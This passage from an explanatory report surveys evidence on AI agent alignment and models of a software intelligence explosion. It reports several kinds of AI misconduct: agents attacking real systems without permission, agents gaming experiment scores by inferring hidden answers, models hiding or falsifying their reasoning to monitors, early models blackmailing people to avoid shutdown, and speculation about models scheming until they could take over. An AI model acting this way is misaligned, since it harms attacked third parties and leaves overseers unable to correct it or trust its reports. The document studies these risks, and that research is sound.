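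Opus 4.7 was mainly reckless. It identified its target as a real company but almost never questioned whether it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often, so permission did affect its behavior, though not enough to make it check.

The internal research model's behavior comes closest to an honest mistake. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, reached the wrong answer, and stopped the attack as soon as it saw its error. But stopping was probably luck, since it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns.

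Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they did. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training, and found no other case of similar severity. Anthropic started the scan by looking for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed other kinds of misconduct.

Better isolation would have prevented all four break-ins, but it would not have made the models aligned. TechSpot reports that Anthropic has said its models are not "perfectly aligned". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a fifth case that misconfiguration can't explain, in which British government testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorized actions online. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety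 tests* reports that agents from both companies took unauthorized actions in the British testing.

### The dispute over how aligned agents are

People can accept all of these findings and still disagree about how aligned today's agents are. The hopeful view is that agents are largely aligned but have some bad habits, which developers can find and train away. Results from Anthropic's newer models support this view. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In Gray Swan's results, Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.

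Another reason for hope is that the misconduct was limited. In most cases the agents were trying too hard to complete an assigned task, and Anthropic thinks its incidents are unlikely to recur in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which METR compiled before the July attack, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its bounds and deceived someone. None of those agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine checks could have caught every case.

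On the pessimistic view, misbehavior rates may be falling only because agents have learned which misbehavior developers look for. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes this less likely, but a model may still recognize a familiar kind of test without having seen the exact questions.

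Some evidence suggests that models adjust to their audience. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see the answer. Its reasoning during the attack would also have misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which accepted that the environment was simulated and found nothing wrong. Other safeguards would have caught the attack.

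The two sides differ most over work that is hard to check. Developers have a good chance of noticing when an agent tampers with a test of its code, and they can train the next model not to do it. But they may never find out that an agent exaggerated the strength of a research result, and training may even reward the exaggeration. The low cheating rates come from tasks where the testers could tell what counted as cheating, so they are weak evidence about tasks where nobody can tell. METR found that models overrate the work of equally capable models, which might reflect dishonesty but could just as well reflect poor judgment.

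The hopeful view therefore has good support for ordinary tasks with clear results, but much less for research and other open-ended work, where neither side has good measurements. This is a problem because using agents to make their successors safe would require trusting them with that kind of work.

Some people inside the companies are worried even though the published rates are falling. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote in September that development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". His claim is mainly about whether safety work can keep up, and it could be true even if today's public agents behave better than last year's.

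### The strongest models

It is much harder to test whether alignment would hold if an agent became too powerful to stop, because nobody can safely create that situation. Cotra writes that researchers have no agreed way to measure how likely stronger AI systems would be to resist human control or take over. The evidence may also be getting less reliable, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

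Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are the nearest thing to a preview of future agents. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safe to release. In internal tests, these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some have hidden their reasoning entirely, or given a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

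Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff, so the article can't establish how dangerous the models are. It also doesn't contradict Gray Swan's low figures for the leading public models, because it concerns different systems. But it suggests that the agents outsiders can test are safer than the companies' agents as a whole.

The companies acknowledged these concerns. OpenAI told Mills that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work is still ahead and that it may slow down or hold back, even if doing so hurts the company. Some employees have discussed keeping future models for internal use only, but Anthropic warned that this wouldn't make them safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports that warning, because an unreleased model carried out most of it from inside OpenAI.

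## Would alignment survive the step to more capable systems?

Nobody knows whether the methods that keep today's agents mostly well behaved would work on much more capable ones. There is a good argument that alignment is easier below superintelligence, but it depends on advantages that people will lose as AI improves. Success now is therefore limited evidence of success later. Many researchers hope that aligned agents can work out how to align their successors. Anthropic's experiments in 2026 show that agents can do some of this research well, at least when a program can score the results.

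### Why alignment may be easier below superintelligence

People can still check much of what agents do and reverse most mistakes. Agents have fewer ways to cause serious harm than a superintelligence would, and they mostly work in situations that resemble their training. If these four premises hold, a developer can notice bad behavior, train it away and test again, without a theory of alignment that covers every possible AI.

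Checking matters most because developers can't fix problems they don't find. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls the present "easy mode" because researchers can still read what a model wrote and see what went wrong. He recalls that most of the early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training examples and rewards to counter this kind of behavior, and the rate of such behavior in tests has been close to zero since September 2025.

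Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that people could understand what the models of the time were doing by reading their work, though they sometimes needed another model's help with long transcripts. That premise is weaker now. By June 2026 Anthropic was reporting that human code review had become a bottleneck because agents were writing so much code. People can probably still check most individual pieces of an agent's work, but they can't check all of it.

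Developers can also withdraw a bad model or retrain it. The break-ins of 2026 did damage, but people kept control of the models responsible and could study what had gone wrong. Withdrawing or retraining a model works only if somebody notices the problem. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a smart, misaligned agent might realize it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to. Retraining would then remove only the faults that agents failed to hide.

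An agent with bad aims can't do much lasting harm if it can't escape from its computers or defeat a competent security team. But its options depend on its access as well as its ability. Carlsmith points out that AIs could sabotage a company's computer security much more easily if they were already doing most of the security work. So if companies gave the same agents more responsibility during the intermediate period, agents with bad aims could do more harm even if their capability stopped rising.

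Training already fails to resemble use in unusual cases. Anthropic's models behaved worst in hacking exercises that had no permitted solution, which the company's earlier tests had not covered. Hubinger distinguishes an AI that behaves well in situations people can check from one that behaves well for the right reasons. People have reason to expect only the second to behave well where they can't check.

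### Why success might not carry over

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives four reasons AIs may become less aligned as they approach superintelligence. They will be more agentic, they will be better at coherent scheming, they will have options unlike anything in their training, and they may generalize in stranger ways.

Hubinger explains how greater agency could undermine alignment. Suppose a developer trains an AI to run a business over a long period and rewards it for making money. Resources, influence and protection from shutdown would all help, so training would favor an AI that sought them and that pursued consistent long-term goals. Such an AI would have a reason to act aligned during training, to keep its developers from changing those goals. Its behavior would then already earn the rewards for good results, so those rewards would no longer correct its goals.

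In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%, the highest of the three routes to misalignment he considered. It was still the route that concerned him most in late 2025. Developers had done little training on long real-world tasks, so it was not very reassuring that the problem hadn't appeared yet.

Misalignment would be harder to find in a model that was better at scheming. Hubinger notes that the misaligned models researchers have caught were easy to catch because their bad intentions appeared in their written reasoning. He thinks this could change as models improve. A language model can imitate many characters, including a superintelligent schemer, but a weak model imitates that one badly. Training a weak model therefore favors simpler characters, and the bad ones behave like villains from stories about AI. A stronger model could imitate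 the schemer well enough for training to favor it.

Unfamiliar options are a problem even without scheming. An agent that has never been able to break out of its test environment has never had to choose whether to, so its record is little evidence of what it would do with the chance. Alexander's point about strange generalization is more speculative, as he acknowledges. He compares a monkey that follows its instincts with a monk who reasons himself into celibacy, and with a genius who has no idea how to behave after following some exotic argument. There is little direct evidence that AI would follow this pattern, and greater intelligence might equally help an AI understand what people meant.

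Alexander treats this as a matter of degree. AIs at the level of top human experts would have gone through part of this change, but perhaps not enough of it to work against people all the time. He thinks the methods that mostly work today might mostly work on them too.

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (early 2026), Boaz Barak observed that models had become more aligned on several measures as they became more capable. He added that alignment was improving too slowly for the rising stakes. If agents misbehaved half as often per task but did ten times as many tasks, there would be five times as many incidents, and more capable agents could make each one worse.

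Hubinger accepts that current models are fairly well aligned, but he doesn't find the trend very reassuring. He uses a scale of difficulty from Chris Olah, another Anthropic researcher, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, the Apollo program, or P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. If alignment is as hard as the steam engine, finding and removing visible bad behavior will be enough. But if it were as hard as Apollo, developers would also have removed visible bad behavior by now, because the hard parts would come only when people could no longer judge the behavior. The improvement in test results is real progress, but it doesn't show how hard alignment is.

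### Having to get it right the first time

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the older argument that researchers have to develop their alignment methods before AI is powerful enough to take over, but the methods have to work after that point, on the first try. People survive their mistakes before then and can learn from them, but one serious failure afterwards could leave nobody able to correct it.

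It is hard to tell whether alignment would survive, partly because an AI's incentives change as it becomes more capable. An agent that would lose a fight with its developers has a good reason to cooperate, whatever it wants. If it later became able to win, that reason would disappear. Until then, a patient misaligned agent could pass all the same tests as an aligned one.

This argument doesn't require AI to improve suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the book's website, that they have no confident view about whether AI will plateau on the way to superintelligence. They add that the AI in the book's fictional catastrophe is not far beyond human ability. If such an AI could really take over, the danger might come during the intermediate period or very close to its end, and stopping short of superintelligence might not avoid it.

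In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Barak disagrees with the idea of a single threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a larger reward until the top one explodes and kills everyone. Barak replies that experience with AI so far doesn't look like this. He also objects that the book describes accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the successful ones.

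Joshua Clymer replies in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* that nobody has to make the whole jump at once. AIs about as capable as people could begin by building a slightly more capable successor that can still be trusted. That task would be quite similar to the one human researchers face now, and the AIs might use the same methods. Carlsmith likewise thinks that one set of methods doesn't have to work at every level of capability, since safe AI could help develop the next set.

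Gradual progress answers part of the argument. If each generation differs only a little from the last, lessons from one are more likely to apply to the next. There would probably also be warnings, because some misaligned agents would overestimate their chances and act too early. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can be reckless enough to reveal themselves.

But some generation would still be the first that could succeed, and its incentives would differ from those of every generation people had tested. If the misaligned agents were patient, there might be no warning. Kokotajlo expects that AI could go through several changes of basic design before superintelligence, and that developers would sometimes have to stop and start again. The outcome probably depends on how hard people try. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, has written that international coordination and large investments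 in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

### Having agents align their successors

OpenAI adopted a version of Clymer's idea in 2023. Its new "Superalignment" team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability and have it solve the rest of the problem. The team gave itself four years, as Leike discussed in the AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

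Leike still favors this approach. He argues that people don't have to align superintelligence themselves if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. Researchers could judge the model's work because it would be in their own field. If people can solve the problem at all, such a model should be able to solve it too.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes the plan as a loop. People first establish that an initial agent isn't secretly working against them. Many copies of that agent then help researchers find ways to align the next one and gather evidence about whether those methods worked. If the evidence is good enough, the new agent is deployed and helps align the one after that. Agents do a larger share of the research each time, and the hope is that no step is too big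 for them.

Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest, human-level AI researchers, thinking at a hundred times human speed, could do it in a few years. This is partly why his group's plan would pause at around that level.

Hubinger supports the plan but doesn't want to depend on it. The hard problems might arise while research still needs a lot of human work, and aligning the AI researcher might require solving some of them first. If developers are racing each other, the agents might also run out of time.

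### The April 2026 experiment

Anthropic tested a small part of this plan in the experiment where a weak model supervises a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong model for an AI that humans can't fully judge. The weak model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and the strong model trains on those labels. The strong model might copy the mistakes, or it might use what it learned in earlier training to do better than the weak model. In the main test, the models predicted which of two chat replies was better. The weak model was about an eighth of the strong model's size.

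*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compares two of the researchers with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct answers. The agents worked for five days, shared results on a forum, and recovered 97%.

The agents worked best with a little direction. Each started from a different vague suggestion, such as trying tools for examining a model's internals. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers. Making the agents follow a fixed workflow also hurt their performance.

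Their discoveries carried over only partly to other problems. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one idea there and used a simple scoring method, so the weak result may be due more to the trial than to the approach.

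The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Others worked out the hidden correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results.

This is strong evidence that agents can search for better training methods when the score is trustworthy, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The student wasn't trying to mislead anyone, and the researchers could calculate the score only because they had the correct answers. Nobody would have those for work beyond human understanding.

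### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), came closer to the real plan. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on improving the safety of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect score, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training process.

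The two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of AI ability, so the result is only weak evidence about how well an agent could align a system far more capable than itself. Sonnet also improved its solution using the same automated audit that produced the final score, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning.

Even so, a weaker model did useful alignment work on a stronger one, as the plan requires at every step. Chen and colleagues worry more about speed. Some failures may appear only when agents work for days, so testing a fix could take many long runs. Alignment research might then keep improving but fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

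### Mistakes that look like good research

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if every agent is honest. Much of alignment research requires judgments that nobody can score. For example, researchers might find that a method makes a small model honest, and then have to decide what this implies about a much stronger one. They can't find out by giving the stronger model a chance to take over and seeing what it does.

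People make systematic mistakes when they judge alignment research. Agents trained on human approval will learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistake, but in alignment research, developers might deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake that made it look safe.

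Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If all ten relied on one assumption that had a 20% chance of being false, that chance would be 20%, and more papers with the same assumption wouldn't lower it. Working in teams may cause further trouble, since Anthropic has found that teams of agents can produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

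Leike thinks agents can make a lot of progress without perfect judgment. Researchers can already measure progress in several parts of the field, including the supervision problem in the April experiment. Agents could try many ideas, discard most of them and replicate the interesting results. Human researchers would also accomplish far more if agents did all the engineering.

He is probably right that agents will speed up most of the work. But somebody still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to build the next system, and that decision is especially hard to score. METR found that models overrate the work of equally capable models, which is a reason not to leave the decision to agents yet.

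### Passing on the right aims

The plan also has to work many times in a row. Suppose each generation of AI has a 0.98 chance of keeping the intended aims, provided that the generation before it kept them. The remaining 2% is the chance that a whole generation ends up with different aims, which is much worse than an agent cheating on 2% of its tasks. The chance that the aims survive ten generations is

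0.98^10 ≈ 0.82,

so a risk that looks small at each step grows to almost one in five. After fifty generations, the chance of survival would be only 0.36.

Catching errors between generations changes this considerably. Suppose developers test each generation before it helps build another, and retrain it whenever the test finds the wrong aims. Let *p* be the chance that training works and *c* the share of failures that the test catches. If the test never rejects a good generation, the chance that an accepted one has the right aims is

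*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

With *p* at 0.98, the results are:

| Share of failures caught | Chance that the aims survive ten generations |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.98 |
| 90% for five generations, then none | 0.89 |

Testing therefore helps most if it keeps working after people stop understanding the systems, which is when it becomes hardest. It also can't make up for a poor training method. If training failed half the time, a test that caught 90% of failures would leave only a 39% chance that alignment survived ten generations. The real chance could be lower, because retraining a model until it passes may select for one that hides its aims well.

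Aims could also drift without any generation clearly failing. If every generation moved 2% further from the original aims, and testers accepted changes of that size, the tenth generation would be about 20% away. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for self-improving models, avoids this by comparing each version with the initial model instead of the previous one.

An AI that redesigns the improvement process might also change the tests, for example by relaxing the standards for accepting a successor. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that developers would then have to recheck their earlier guarantees. Mathematical results on whether self-modifying AI keeps its goals apply to idealized agents, and experiments have covered only short sequences of updates.

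Nobody has measured the 0.98, and it probably wouldn't stay constant. Anthropic considers it possible that the rare misalignment in today's models will compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. It also considers it possible that models will find solutions people haven't found, or be wise enough to halt development if they can't find any. The risk could then fall with each generation. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, most of the risk comes with the first generation that could take over, so nine successful steps would be little evidence that the tenth would succeed.

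## Why might the period be short?

The intermediate period could end quickly if AI took over AI research, because each generation of AI would then help build a better one. Researchers now express Good's idea of an intelligence explosion as a simple equation, in which progress accelerates if a number called the returns to research is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Most central estimates are between 1 and 2, but the data are too poor to rule out a value below 1.

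### Better AI on the same chips

AI gets better when developers use more compute or better software. Software here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools that turn a model into an agent. Chips and data centers take years to build, but a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately. This is why Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

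The feedback loop would start once AI could do all the work of an AI company's researchers. The company would run many copies on chips it already had. If the copies found a way to do the same work with half the computing power, the company could run twice as many copies on the same chips, or use the freed chips to train a smarter model. Either way, it would have a stronger workforce looking for the next improvement.

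That workforce could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as a researcher's working day, the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Given the uncertainty, the number could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million.

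The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. The first such AI might be far more expensive, as the research group Forethought explains in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If it had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Software improvements would then bring the cost down.

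A bigger workforce would speed up research, but the speed-up might not last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. In an example with invented numbers from Forethought, one AI writes one paper a month and it takes two papers to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. But if it takes six papers, they need three months, and if the doubling after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

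### The standard model

The usual equation comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be software efficiency, roughly the amount of useful work AI can do with a given amount of compute, and let *R* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* reflects duplicated work. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them do the same things or wait for each other. The exponent *β* reflects ideas getting harder to find. If *β* is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency makes further progress about 24% slower for the same effort.

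The returns to research, *r* = *λ*/*β*, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate *r* from the history of human research, before AI does any of it. While people do the research, *R* grows as fast as companies can hire. For *A* to grow at a steady rate, the extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so *λ* times the growth rate of *R* must equal *β* times the growth rate of *A*. Dividing the growth rate of *A* by the growth rate of *R* therefore gives *r*.

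Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, twice the efficiency means twice the workforce, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting this into the equation leaves

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β* (which puts *r* above 1) and slows if *λ* is smaller. The table shows the effect over ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times more efficient, if the first takes three months.

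| *λ* and *β* | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 | 13% shorter | Under 4 weeks | 17 months |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1 | The same | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.6 and 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | Almost 8 months | 50 months |

When *r* is 1.5, the doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. If the first takes time *T*, the total is

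*T* × (1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + …) = *T* / (1 − 2^(−0.2)) ≈ 7.7 *T*,

or about 23 months if *T* is three months. When *r* is 0.8, the sum has no limit. Efficiency keeps rising, but ever more slowly.

Forecasts with the same *r* can still differ a lot in speed, because the difference between *λ* and *β* determines how long each doubling takes relative to the last. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

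However, a *λ* of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated work should keep *λ* at or below 1. With the same *r* but a *λ* of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years, which is still fast but would give people twice as long to notice and respond.

### Why the infinity is an artefact

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone working on these models believes efficiency would really become infinite. An equation can describe part of a process well and fail later, as exponential growth describes a population until it becomes overcrowded. Any task takes a minimum amount of computing, so *r* must eventually fall below 1 and reach zero at the limit.

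The equation also has no minimum time for a round of improvement. In the example where *r* is 1.5, the 51st doubling would take about two hours and the 101st less than eight seconds. But AI researchers would have to test an idea and often train a new model, which can now take months. Ord shows that if each round takes some fixed minimum time, efficiency can never become infinite, however large the gains per round.

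The infinity also depends on the exact form of the equation. If *A* rose at a rate proportional to *A* × log *A*, growth would be faster than exponential forever, but *A* would still be finite at every date. Historical data could hardly distinguish this curve from one that reaches infinity in a finite time.

The period could still end suddenly. Reaching superintelligence would take a finite but unknown number of doublings, and AI might complete them long before any physical limit slowed it down.

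### Estimating the returns to research

Forethought relies mainly on estimates from *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* by Epoch AI, a research institute. The best data concern image recognition, where researchers tracked how much computing it took to train a system to a given accuracy. Comparing this with the growing number of researchers gives an *r* of about 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

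These figures leave out some improvements, such as those developers make after a model's main training. They also come from years when researchers' compute was growing. After allowing for the missing improvements, Forethought's first paper put *r* at roughly 1 to 4. With hardware held constant, its best guess fell to between 0.5 and 2.

A second paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), makes the adjustments one at a time:

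| Adjustment | Estimate of *r* afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None (image recognition) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces smarter AI | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for easy gains on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are little more than educated guesses. For example, Forethought doubled *r* in the first adjustment because small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Because the steps effectively multiply, leaving out this doubling would halve the final estimate to 0.6, and progress would fade. Forethought also separately estimated *r* at 1 to 2 by counting only the cost of running AI, but it didn't apply the later deductions for fixed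 hardware to that figure. To allow for the uncertainty, its simulations use values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

### Simulating what happens next

The simulations begin when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the thinking that goes into research by 900, but progress would speed up much less, because the AIs would duplicate some work and have to share the same chips for experiments. Forethought surveyed five researchers and tried several rough calculations, most of which suggested software would improve 10 to 28 times as fast. It chose a range of 2 to 32, with a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

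Each run of the simulation draws the initial speed-up, *r* and the other uncertain numbers at random. It then moves forward one doubling at a time, using the rule

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)).

This is the rule from the standard model, with *p* in place of *λ*. Forethought's median for *p* is only 0.3, because research also needs compute for experiments, which the simulation holds constant. As software improves, *r* falls steadily, reaching zero when software can improve no further. Forethought guesses that this limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, based on how efficiently people learn and how much more efficiently an ideal learner might.

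The results are measured in years of total AI progress at recent rates. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software and half to extra compute, so three years of total progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software gains.

| Progress | Chance of fitting into a year or less | Chance of fitting into four months or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least three years | About 60% | About 40% |
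| At least ten years | About 20% | About 10% |

The initial eightfold speed-up contributes much more to these numbers than the acceleration that follows. With the median values for *r* and *p*, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the last. If software kept improving eight times as fast for a year without accelerating further, that would amount to four years of total progress. Reaching ten years of progress in a year usually requires either an unusually large initial speed-up or an *r* that stays well above 1 for a long time.

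Even a fizzle could therefore end the intermediate period. In an example from Forethought's first paper, *r* is 0.7 and software efficiency initially doubles every month. Progress then slows, with the next doublings taking 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still becomes about 30 times more efficient within a year. Whether *r* is above 1 determines what happens in the long run, but the length of the period depends at least as much on how fast research is going when AI takes it over and how far away superintelligence is.

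By Forethought's rough estimate, six years of progress would multiply effective compute (compute times software efficiency) by about a million. Ryan Greenblatt has estimated that this might mean a thousand times as many AIs, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. Each AI's lead over the top human expert would be about three times the top expert's lead over a median one. The AI Futures Project's test for superintelligence requires only twice the top expert's lead. If these guesses are right, six years of progress would be enough to pass the test for research skill, and the chance of making that much progress within one year is between 20% and 60%.

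The model leaves out things that would slow progress, including any pause for people to check that the AI is safe. It also leaves out new chips, which would speed progress up. Allowing time to train each new generation barely changes the results, because the simulated company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. In a version where automation builds up gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to about 30%. Forethought calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers.

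### Is the loop strong enough yet?

AI already does part of the research, so progress might begin to accelerate by itself before full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for when this would happen, at any stage of automation, without more people or chips. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is above 1: *r*, how much capability AI gains from better software, and how much research effort it adds by being more capable.

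They take *r* to be about 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with an Epoch AI index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, which is only about 9% per point.

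Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure may be even lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and each point has probably been adding more as models improve. The calculation is decent evidence that the loop was too weak over that period, but we can't infer from it how soon the loop will be strong enough.

The loop could also stall after a strong start. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the cost of training would only halve. Progress would then slow until AI learned to improve the other process.

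The acceleration might also be limited to work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. That could delay superintelligence, though not for long if AI researchers soon fixed the remaining weaknesses.

### Weak data and how to improve them

The historical estimates leave open whether *r* is above 1. The three fields that Chan and colleagues use have central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range is entirely above 1. These ranges also don't include the chance that the model is wrong.

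Compute is the most serious problem. The numbers of researchers and chips grew together, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and much of the rest from a handful of innovations that help more as developers use more compute. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would make less progress than the historical record suggests. Forethought's median result assumes that thinking and compute contribute equally to research. If compute contributed two-thirds, the same values of *λ* and *β* would give an *r* of 0.8 instead of 1.2. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that an explosion could happen only if thinking can readily replace compute in research.

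The measures of effort are also poor. Some estimates count only the people who published papers in a field, leaving out researchers in neighboring fields whose ideas it used. If the neighboring fields grew more slowly, total effort did too, and the true *r* is higher than estimated; if they grew faster, it is lower. Most of the estimates measure how efficiently developers can train AI, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run it. Intelligence is even harder to account for. A million mediocre researchers might never have an idea that one brilliant researcher would, so smarter AI could contribute far more than the equivalent number of extra copies.

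Finally, economists tested the model on economies and industries that grew by a few percent a year. Applying it to a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a year or two extrapolates far beyond those cases.

Experiments could resolve some of this. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and measure how much each team achieves. This would be expensive, but less so if the labor came from AI instead of people. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. It would also help if companies published how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI, since outsiders have almost no data on how much they spend running AI.

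Some evidence might come without an experiment. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a blog post from January 2026, argues that faster progress alone wouldn't prove much, because companies might just be running more experiments on more chips. If progress kept accelerating after the supply of chips stopped growing quickly, that would be much stronger evidence that *r* is above 1. So would important discoveries by universities and other groups with little compute, or methods from small experiments that kept working in the largest models.

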